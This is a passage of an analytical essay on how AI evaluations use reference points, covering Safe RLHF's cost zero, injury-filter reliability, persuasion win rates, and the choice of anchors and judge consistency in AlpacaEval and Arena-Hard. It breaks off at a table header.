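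Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. A penalty on cost grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once it is below. The position of zero therefore affects what the policy learns, whereas centring a helpfulness reward does not. If the crowdworkers had used a stricter definition of harm, more answers would have had positive costs and the penalty would have lasted longer, even with the same rankings. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy could meet a limit of zero with 10% of its answers at a cost of +4 and the other 90% at −1.

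Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's after three rounds. In pairwise comparisons for harmlessness, the final model gained 238 Elo points over Alpaca-7B from human judges and 268 from GPT-4, or win rates of about 80% and 82%. A judge that considered only the safe and unsafe labels would have given the final model a win rate of 75.3%, and a perfectly safe model 76.5%. The judges must often have preferred the final model's answer when both answers had the same label, presumably by comparing degrees of harm. The Elo gain alone could not have shown that about one answer in 40 was still harmful. It would also have been smaller against a safer opponent than Alpaca-7B, even with the harmful share unchanged at 2.45%.

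### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the two parts of this loss can conflict. When one of two safe answers is slightly more harmful, the ranking pushes its cost up while its safe label pushes it down. They say that with enough rankings, the cost model will give a positive cost to an answer that people labelled safe.

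In their counterexample, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second safe answer has cost c. The data contain N comparisons that rank it as more harmful than the very safe one, and K labels that mark it as safe. The part of the loss that depends on c is

L(c) = −N log σ(c + 0.9) − K log σ(−c)

The probability of the wrong verdict sets the strength of each push. At c = 0, this probability is 0.29 for a comparison and 0.5 for a label, so c becomes positive once there are more than about 1.73 comparisons per label. Pandit and colleagues assume that K answers produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons and K labels. Five answers then give two comparisons per label, and the best value of c is about 0.1. Ten answers give 4.5 comparisons per label, and the best value rises to about 0.8.

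The algebra is right, but the assumption about the number of labels does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula counts the labels of both answers with each comparison, so N and K are equal here and the best value of c is −0.45. With any number of answers, the best cost for a safe answer is never above zero, provided that the rankings agree with the labels and each cost can vary freely. If the highest cost among the safe answers were above zero, lowering it would always reduce the loss. Each comparison with another safe answer would push that cost up with a strength of at most 0.5, but the label counted with the comparison would push it down with a strength of more than 0.5. Comparisons with unsafe answers would push it down further.

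The counterexample also depends on fixing the very safe answer's cost at −0.9. Nothing in the example keeps that cost from falling, and if it could fall, the ranking could be satisfied without raising c above zero. The counterexample does apply to a program that counts each answer's label only once, at least if something else keeps the safest answers' costs from falling.

Pandit and colleagues make a mistake in their second numerical argument. They calculate a loss of 12.2 for a pair whose costs are already right (−0.92 for the safe answer and 2.61 for the unsafe one) and conclude that the method over-penalises safe answers. But they put the safe answer where the formula requires the more harmful one. With the answers in the correct positions, the loss is 0.44.

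Pandit and colleagues' tests on real answers are stronger evidence that something was wrong with the zero. Experts checked answers that Safe RLHF's policy gave to 1,000 prompts. Pandit and colleagues' cost model classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86, so it had rejected at least 628 safe answers. It gave a positive cost to advice to call a locksmith, and to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues think it reacted to alarming keywords, which fits these errors better than the counterexample does. Labels set the zero on the training prompts, but a network can still misplace it on other kinds of prompts.

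They propose dropping the rankings and training the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. In Dai and colleagues' terms, this keeps the comparisons with the virtual answer and removes those between real answers. On XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the new cost model scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's answers and the old one 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human verdicts. The new model was also trained on different data, 2,500 examples chosen partly to include harmless uses of sensitive words, so the change of loss may not explain all of the improvement. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. Safe and unsafe labels don't show how harmful an unsafe answer is, which may make them a poorer guide for training a policy.

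Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy with their cost model, and people compared its answers on 1,172 prompts with those of three other policies. SACPO and P-SACPO are variants of another safety training method. The table gives the results for harmlessness.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 677 | 455 | 40 | 59.5% | 59.8% |
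| SACPO | 554 | 509 | 109 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| P-SACPO | 127 | 97 | 948 | 51.3% | 56.7% |

The policy's win rate varied by eight points between rows, although its harmfulness did not change. P-SACPO appears to be the closest rival if ties count as half a win, and SACPO appears to be the closest if ties are excluded. None of these figures measures the share of unsafe answers.

### A filter judged against the unfiltered generator

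A relative score works well when the reference is the same system without the change under study. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used such a score and measured safety separately. The system was meant to continue a story by one sentence without ever introducing an injury to a character. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to include an injury.

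A filter can achieve perfect safety by rejecting everything, so Ziegler and colleagues also checked that filtering did not make the stories worse. They defined quality as the filtered generator's win rate against the unfiltered one, as judged by people, so 50% meant no loss. They then chose the strictest setting at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. At that setting, the four classifiers tested could reject any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, quality was between 49.2% and 49.6%, with margins of about 0.7 points.

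To measure safety, they counted failures, meaning sentences that contained an injury. About 2.4% of the unfiltered generator's sentences did. Each classifier missed two or three of 2,447 such sentences, and the filtered generator's estimated failure rate was between 2 and 5 in 100,000. By the formula above, a judge that looked only at injuries would have given the filtered generator a win rate of 51.2% against the unfiltered one. That is only 1.2 points above an even score, despite a several hundredfold reduction in failures, because the reference was already safe 97.6% of the time.

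The differences in failure rate among the four classifiers were also within the margin of error, even though three of them had trained on examples that people or programs wrote to fool earlier versions. The benefit of this training appeared when contractors tried to fool the classifiers. Using a tool that suggested word changes, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the one with the most adversarial training.

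The quality score would have been much less useful with a stronger reference, such as the sentence the story's human author wrote. Suppose the unfiltered generator beat the author 10% of the time, and a clumsy filter reduced the generator's win rate against its unfiltered version to 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the filtered generator would still beat the author 6.9% of the time. The drop in win rate would be about three points instead of ten, and a damaging filter might pass as harmless. The unfiltered generator is the right reference for measuring how much the filter reduces quality, although a score of 49.4% against it does not show that either version writes well.

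### Persuasion measured against human arguments

Developers also use relative scores to measure dangerous abilities, where a high win rate is a warning. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a persuasion test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies and had models write replies to the same posts. Human graders then gave 3,000 ratings of how persuasive the replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

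The resulting percentile was the probability that a random reply from the model would get a higher rating than a random human reply. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between about 80% and 90%. OpenAI treated a score above 95% as clearly superhuman and rated o1's persuasion risk as medium.

This percentile is o1's win rate against a randomly chosen human reply, and a stronger reference could lower it a great deal. If every o1 reply were at exactly the 85th percentile, it would beat the best of five random human replies only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), because it would have to beat all five. If the quality of o1's replies varied around the same average, the figure could be anywhere between 44% and 85%. The test therefore can't show how o1 compares with the best writers, and OpenAI concluded only that it was about as persuasive as people and did not outperform the top ones. A weaker reference would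 raise the win rate. For example, if two thirds of the human replies were jokes that always lost, the same model would reach 95%.

The card also includes a test with GPT-4o as the reference, in which people chose between two short political messages written for social media. The released version of o1 refused the task, but a version without its safety measures won 47.1% of the comparisons. The tasks differ, so the change of reference may not explain the whole drop from 80–90%. But GPT-4o had scored in the same range as o1 against human replies, so one would expect a result near 50%.

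For questions about biological threats, OpenAI chose a stronger human reference. Biologists compared the models' answers with answers drawn from the three highest-scoring ones by experts with internet access. The version of o1 without safety measures won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure. Its win rates would presumably have been higher against randomly chosen expert answers. Even with the stronger reference, win rates don't measure how often the model's answers were correct, because an answer can be more accurate than an expert's and still contain an error that ruins the procedure.

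OpenAI no longer reports the persuasion tests in its main safety assessments. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) still relied on two persuasion evaluations with human raters. In April 2025, the company revised its rules for deciding which dangerous abilities to track, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now focuses on three areas. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would stop specifically evaluating models for persuasion, although recent models had already reached medium risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company will address persuasion through other measures, including limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities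 as its tracked categories, as did the GPT-6 Astra card two months earlier.

### Absolute rates on prompts chosen from old failures

Most of the safety results in the GPT-6 Astra card are absolute rates, such as the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's policies. Earlier models are still a reference, because they influenced which prompts went into the tests. OpenAI built many of the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also had other models write jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that targeted past GPT models. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use and that the older models are expected to score low on the jailbreaks.

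This selection can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 2% of prompts, independently. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 98%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI took half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This helps detect a model that has only learned to resist the attacker it was trained against, but the prompts still targeted older models.

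Tests on ordinary tasks are less exposed to this problem. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

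## AlpacaEval: ranking models by one fixed opponent

Benchmarks for ordinary chat answers usually report a win rate against an anchor, because these answers have no equivalent of an unsafe rate that labellers can count. A popular example is AlpacaEval, which a Stanford group released in 2023. It has 805 instructions from several collections of chatbot prompts. A model answers all of them, a language-model judge compares each answer with the anchor's stored answer, and the model's score is its win rate. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes.

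### The change of anchor

The original anchor was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the original judge was GPT-4. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with this anchor, so a better model could score less than five points higher. On 3 January 2024 the maintainers replaced the anchor with GPT-4 Turbo. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, they wanted a more challenging benchmark that better reflected the state of the art. In the same update they made GPT-4 Turbo the judge, which cut the price by about half, and began using the probability it gave to each answer instead of a single choice.

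| Model | Win rate, original version | Win rate, new version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| Gap in points | 68.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-4 went from winning nearly every comparison to losing three quarters of them, although the model was no worse. If only the anchor had changed, and win rates followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the log odds of GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B would have stayed 4.03 apart. With GPT-4 at 23.6%, Alpaca-7B would then have scored about 0.5%, but it scored 2.6%. The new judge or the averaging over instructions may account for the difference, but the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

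Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, so it has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge in August 2025, but scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

### Length control

AlpacaEval's judges tend to prefer longer answers, as did the annotators who supplied its human comparisons. Always picking the longer answer matched the annotators' majority choice 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator and 69.2% for the original GPT-4 judge. Because the judge and the annotators shared this preference, one could not detect it by measuring how often they agreed.

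Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what each win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the anchor's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b | x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Here m is the model, b is the anchor and θ is overall strength. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters for this model. The last term allows for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which affects each model to a different degree ψ.

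Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which became the default score on 12 March 2024. The anchor still scores 50% against itself. Dubois and colleagues also limited φ slightly, because a developer could otherwise shorten answers wherever a model did badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length.

The table shows win rates in percent for models told to be concise, given no extra instruction, or told to be as detailed as possible.

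| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Length control put GPT-4 ahead of Mixtral, which had led on raw win rate. It also brought the whole ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

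Claude 2.1's length-controlled score still varied by 12 points depending on how much detail it was told to give. The regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so it may remove some deserved advantage along with the bias.

The regression gives each model a score on each instruction, θ_m + ψ_m γ_x, so it can predict the result against any other anchor. AlpacaEval's documentation lists this as a benefit. But the prediction is reliable only if the judge's preferences on each instruction fit a single ordering of the models.

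### Two measures of non-transitivity

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 20 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of models on the AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged four selected trios. Each judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and its verdict was the average of the four probabilities.

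One measure of inconsistency is the share of instructions on which a judge's three pairwise verdicts on a trio of models do not fit any ordering. A win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. The measure includes full cycles as well as contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C.

The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the probabilities themselves. It predicts each pair's probability from the other two pairs with the Bradley-Terry model:

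p̂(A beats B) = σ(logit p(A beats C) − logit p(B beats C)), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

It then takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the observed p and the predicted p̂, which is the average of their KL divergences from the midpoint between them. The deviation is the mean of this divergence over the three pairs, and it is zero when all three probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.5. Bradley-Terry predicts 0.778 for A against C, 0.3 for A against B and 0.4 for B against C, so all three pairs add to the deviation.

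The two measures can give conflicting results. If A has a 52% chance of beating B, and B has a 52% chance of beating C, both results count as ties. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a 54% chance of beating C, which counts as a win. This case adds to the share of non-transitive cases, even though the judge has followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and its soft deviation is zero.

### How often verdicts conflict

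The table gives the percentage of non-transitive cases for each trio. The last column comes from the conference version of the study, in which Xu and colleagues added GPT-4o mini as a judge.

| Trio, strongest first by raw AlpacaEval win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (both gaps large) | 4.0 | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (second gap small) | 6.0 | 22.5 | 3.6 |
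| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first gap small) | 4.0 | 22.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 of March 2023 (both gaps small) | 8.5 | 20.9 | 3.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most often when all three models were close, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so on more than a fifth of instructions regardless of the gaps between the models. The soft deviation was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4 Turbo, about 0.26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.10 to 0.12 for GPT-4o mini. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments were contradictory for 17% to 28% of prompts, compared with at most 5.5% for the other two judges.

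Ties account for most of these cases. When Xu and colleagues counted every probability above 50% as a win, the share fell below 3% for both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

The low figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is not evidence of good judgment, because on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging the two orders cancelled this position bias but left other fixed biases that are transitive, such as a preference for length. If a judge always picked the longer answer, its preferences would be consistent regardless of the answers' quality.

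### The part played by answer order

In the four trios, GPT-4 Turbo produced 180 non-transitive cases, 178 of them on instructions where at least one preference depended on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that order is a major cause but not the only one, and that judges may also have rock-paper-scissors preferences between similar answers. The two remaining cases are weak evidence for such preferences. The link with order also doesn't prove that order caused the other 178, because closely matched answers make both non-transitivity and order dependence more likely.

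A more direct test compared the averaged verdicts with verdicts from one random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases on order-sensitive instructions by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio of models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it increased them by 4% to 17%, because many of its averaged verdicts were ties.

Less sensitivity to order did not always mean fewer contradictions. When GPT-4 Turbo had to explain its reasoning before choosing, the number of instructions with stable preferences in the closest trio rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking for an explanation reduced the non-transitive cases only from 68 to 64.

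### Why the ranking depends on the anchor

Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts produced no cycle among any three of the 20 models, but the ranking still changed with the anchor. The table shows two models' win rates against two possible anchors.

| Anchor | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 72% |

GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4 Turbo when the anchor is Llama-3-70B, but below it when the anchor is Claude 3 Opus. Changing the anchor can reverse two models' order even if no head-to-head win rate is on the wrong side of 50%, as a cycle would require. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each won 50% against the other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

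Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. These figures may overstate the instability. Two rankings that disagree on eight of 20 positions could differ by only four swaps between neighbours, which change the order of four of the 190 pairs.

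A transitive judge can also produce the instability that Xu and colleagues attribute to non-transitive verdicts, as the example of the steady model A and the uneven model C in the opening section shows. A and C each win 50% against the other, and C wins 74.9% against the weak reference, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 74.9% for A as well. A wins 95.3%. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model on every prompt, but win rates averaged over uneven prompts do not. Sensitivity to the anchor is a weakness of the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts are non-transitive.

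Chance also matters when models are close. When each comparison used one random order and a single call, a cycle did appear: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. With averaged verdicts, all three head-to-head win rates were between 49% and 51%.

### Replacing the anchor with a tournament

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking. The table gives two rank correlations in percent. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

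| Method | Spearman, raw | Spearman, length-controlled | Kendall, raw | Kendall, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one anchor | 81.4 | 95.0 | 63.2 | 82.1 |
| Round-robin tournament | 85.4 | 96.4 | 68.4 | 86.3 |

Expressed as pairs of models, the Kendall figures mean that AlpacaEval with length control ordered 173 of the 190 pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena, and the tournament ordered 177 the same way. The four-pair improvement could easily be specific to this set of 20 models. Length control alone had raised AlpacaEval's total from 155 to 173, so correcting the judge's bias helped much more than replacing the anchor, at least when measured against a human ranking that was itself adjusted for style.

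Adding opponents can't correct a bias that the judge has in every match. For example, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Yi-Large's answers to those of every other model, so the tournament without length control ranked Yi-Large first, while Chatbot Arena ranked it sixth.

A tournament still has a reference, which is the pool of models in it. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking orders models by their average win rate against the rest of the pool. Adding several similar models could therefore change the order of the others.

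The main drawback of a full tournament is the number of judge calls. With four calls per comparison, ranking 20 models takes about 612,000 calls, ten times as many as comparing 19 models with one anchor. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a version that needs fewer comparisons, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), named after the Swiss system used in chess. The program first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking. It then updates the Bradley-Terry scores, picks the remaining opponent with the closest score, and repeats. Adding a model to a ranking of M models takes about log₂ M pairings, or 8 instead of 200 for a leaderboard of 200. Building a ranking of 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190.

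In repeated tests on random subsets of the 20 models, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the full tournament did, and both did better than AlpacaEval. These tests did not use length control.

Both kinds of tournament still rely on a single judge. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) combine many judges and estimate how sharply each one responds to differences in quality. Judge k prefers model i to model j with probability σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where s is a model's score and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to quality. A judge with γ_k near zero is close to guessing. In their simulations, treating all judges as equally reliable gave biased scores, and more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values. But the method has no outside standard of quality, so if most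 of the judges favoured long answers, it could give the most weight to those that did so most reliably.

### Newer judges

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now old, and later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) sums up the literature as finding that non-transitivity is common, varies with the model and task, and is worse with weaker judges. But *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, found full cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, so the newer models did worse. These rates exclude cases where two verdicts had already ruled out a cycle, so they are higher than the share of all trios would be.

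The closest check with models from 2026 found no full cycles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare texts within two sets that people had already rated, one of 200 school reading passages and one of 200 student essays. In nearly all the violations of transitivity, the judge called two of the three pairs ties and picked a winner in the third. Brocai and Becker argue that this pattern can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

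They also question whether consistency is a good way to choose a judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two scores. A reversed verdict is therefore weak evidence of an error when the scores are close and strong evidence when they are far apart. The usual measures of consistency count both cases equally.

The results support this argument. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma also had more non-transitive trios, at 27.2% against 10.7%. But the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation for overall consistency was 0.56, which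 was not statistically significant with so few data points. The texts were not chatbot answers, and none of the judges was a frontier model, so the study does not establish how the best judges of 2026 would behave on AlpacaEval.

Other researchers try to remove the contradictions before ranking. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt several times, count the cycles among the models' results on each version, and discard the versions with too many. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model, or an extension that allows ties, to the rest. Discarding inconsistent results necessarily makes the remainder more consistent, but it would not remove a bias towards longer answers, because that bias produces no cycles.

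## Arena-Hard: twenty-two anchors compared

AlpacaEval's change of anchor altered its scores, but two anchors are too few to show what makes a good one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 anchors on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users. Mid-level models generally made good anchors, and the strongest model made the worst.

### The anchors Arena-Hard has used

The Chatbot Arena team first tried this kind of benchmark with a fairly weak anchor. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test of 350 prompts that compared every model with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Arena-Hard followed in April 2024, with 500 prompts and a stronger anchor, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Li, Chiang and colleagues call GPT-4 a "strong baseline model" in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) and give no other reason for choosing it.

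GPT-4, the anchor, came fourth of 36 models on the first leaderboard, and the other 35 scored 28% against it on average. This did little visible harm to the benchmark's ability to separate models. Among 20 well-known models, 87.4% of pairs had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval. But their scores ranged from 8.6% to 82.6%, and models that far apart are easy to rank with almost any anchor.

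Newer models soon surpassed this anchor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models scored against it on a scale from 0 to 1, with OpenAI's o1-mini first at 0.79. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the anchor for 500 hard programming and mathematics prompts (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Researchers can also choose their own anchor, and some pick a very strong one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

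### The inverted U

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2.0, of which 250 are creative writing. Five open models acted as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of the 22 models on every prompt, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total. Each judge's comparisons produced 22 rankings, one for each possible anchor, plus a ranking from all pairs. The human standard was the models' Chatbot Arena scores from September 2025.

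The study made only enough comparisons for one verdict per prompt and pair of models. Arena-Hard collects two, one for each order of the answers, so the study's results may contain more position bias than the benchmark's own scores.

The table shows six of the 22 anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The Kendall correlations come from the study's results for each anchor. Informativeness is the share of comparisons with the anchor in which two tested models receive different verdicts.

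| Anchor | Correlation with all-pairs ranking | Correlation with human ranking | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Using Gemma as the anchor reversed the order of 5 of the 231 model pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking. Using o3, the strongest model, reversed 21. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the all-pairs ranking, did almost as badly as o3. The correlations with the all-pairs ranking form an upside-down U when plotted against the anchor's strength.

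On the strong side of the U, all five judges' rankings agreed least with both standards when o3 was the anchor. The weak side is less regular. With the two GPT-OSS judges, Maverick was among the eight best anchors for matching the all-pairs ranking. Judges rank the models differently, so these two may not have ranked Maverick as a weak model.

A repeat of the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, showed a stronger effect from weak anchors. Using Falcon 40B, an old open model, as the anchor reversed 11 of the 55 model pairs, while using Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B reversed only one. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the one AlpacaEval uses as its official anchor, was the second-worst choice, with six reversals. By contrast, Arena-Hard's anchor, o3-mini, was one of the best choices with most of the judges.

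The all-pairs ranking is a limited standard because it contains the judge's biases. With DeepSeek as judge, Qwen3 235B was a poor anchor for reproducing the all-pairs ranking but the second-best for matching the human ranking. It was among the top three for matching the human ranking with four of the five judges. DeepSeek's all-pairs ranking had a correlation of 0.495 with the human one, and six single anchors did better. Some of them may have done so by chance, since the best of 22 results usually looks better than it is.

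All these correlations with human judgments are modest. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of Arena-Hard had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with Chatbot Arena. The later set of models may be harder to rank. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings become much less accurate when the models are close in ability.

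### Why extreme anchors reveal less

Suppose that a share q of the tested models beats the anchor on a given prompt and the rest lose to it. If we pick two models at random, the chance that the first wins and the second loses is about q(1 − q). The opposite result is equally likely, so

P(different verdicts) = 2q(1 − q)

This is 50% when half the models beat the anchor, 18% when a tenth or nine tenths do, and zero when all or none do. (In a small group the maximum is slightly higher. If 21 models split 10 to 11, 110 of their 210 pairs get different verdicts, or 52%.)

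A benchmark averages this quantity over its prompts. Writing μ for the average of q over all prompts,

average informativeness = 2μ(1 − μ) − 2 Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q from prompt to prompt. The first term favours an anchor in the middle of the group, while the second penalises an anchor whose performance is uneven. If an anchor is excellent at mathematics and poor at creative writing, 10% of models might beat it on half the prompts and 90% on the other half. The average model would then win exactly half its comparisons, but only 18% of the comparisons would be informative. A middle place on the leaderboard is not enough by itself.

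No model beat o3 on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't separate models that beat o3 from models that don't. Even if the models split evenly on the other 250 prompts, only about 17% of all comparisons could show such a difference.

The measured figure for o3 is much higher, 45.5%, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted five verdicts: a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss and a clear loss. Two models that lose to o3 still get different verdicts if one loses clearly and the other slightly. At least 28 of the 45.5 points must come from such differences among models that did not beat o3. Counting five verdicts also explains how o3-mini could reach 61%, since the limit of about one half applies only when wins and losses are the only verdicts. With five verdicts, the limit is 80%, reached when all five are equally common.

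Plain win rates and the study's own rankings both treat a clear loss the same as a slight one. The study's rankings with o3 as the anchor therefore contained even less information than one would infer from the 45.5% figure. Arena-Hard's official scoring preserves some of the difference by counting a clear win or loss three times. Li and colleagues had found that this separated models effectively, as one would expect with an anchor that beat most of them.

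Across the 22 anchors, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with DeepSeek's all-pairs ranking. Without o3, the published figures give about 49%, so the relationship does not depend on one extreme anchor.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Low informativeness means that a benchmark needs more prompts. To compare models A and B through an anchor, one can discard the prompts on which both get the same verdict and count how often A does better on the rest. This is a sign test. If A does better with probability p, the number of informative prompts needed is approximately

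n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. For p = 0.55, n is 617. Dividing this by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts. The table gives the results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts with o3-mini | Total prompts with o3 |
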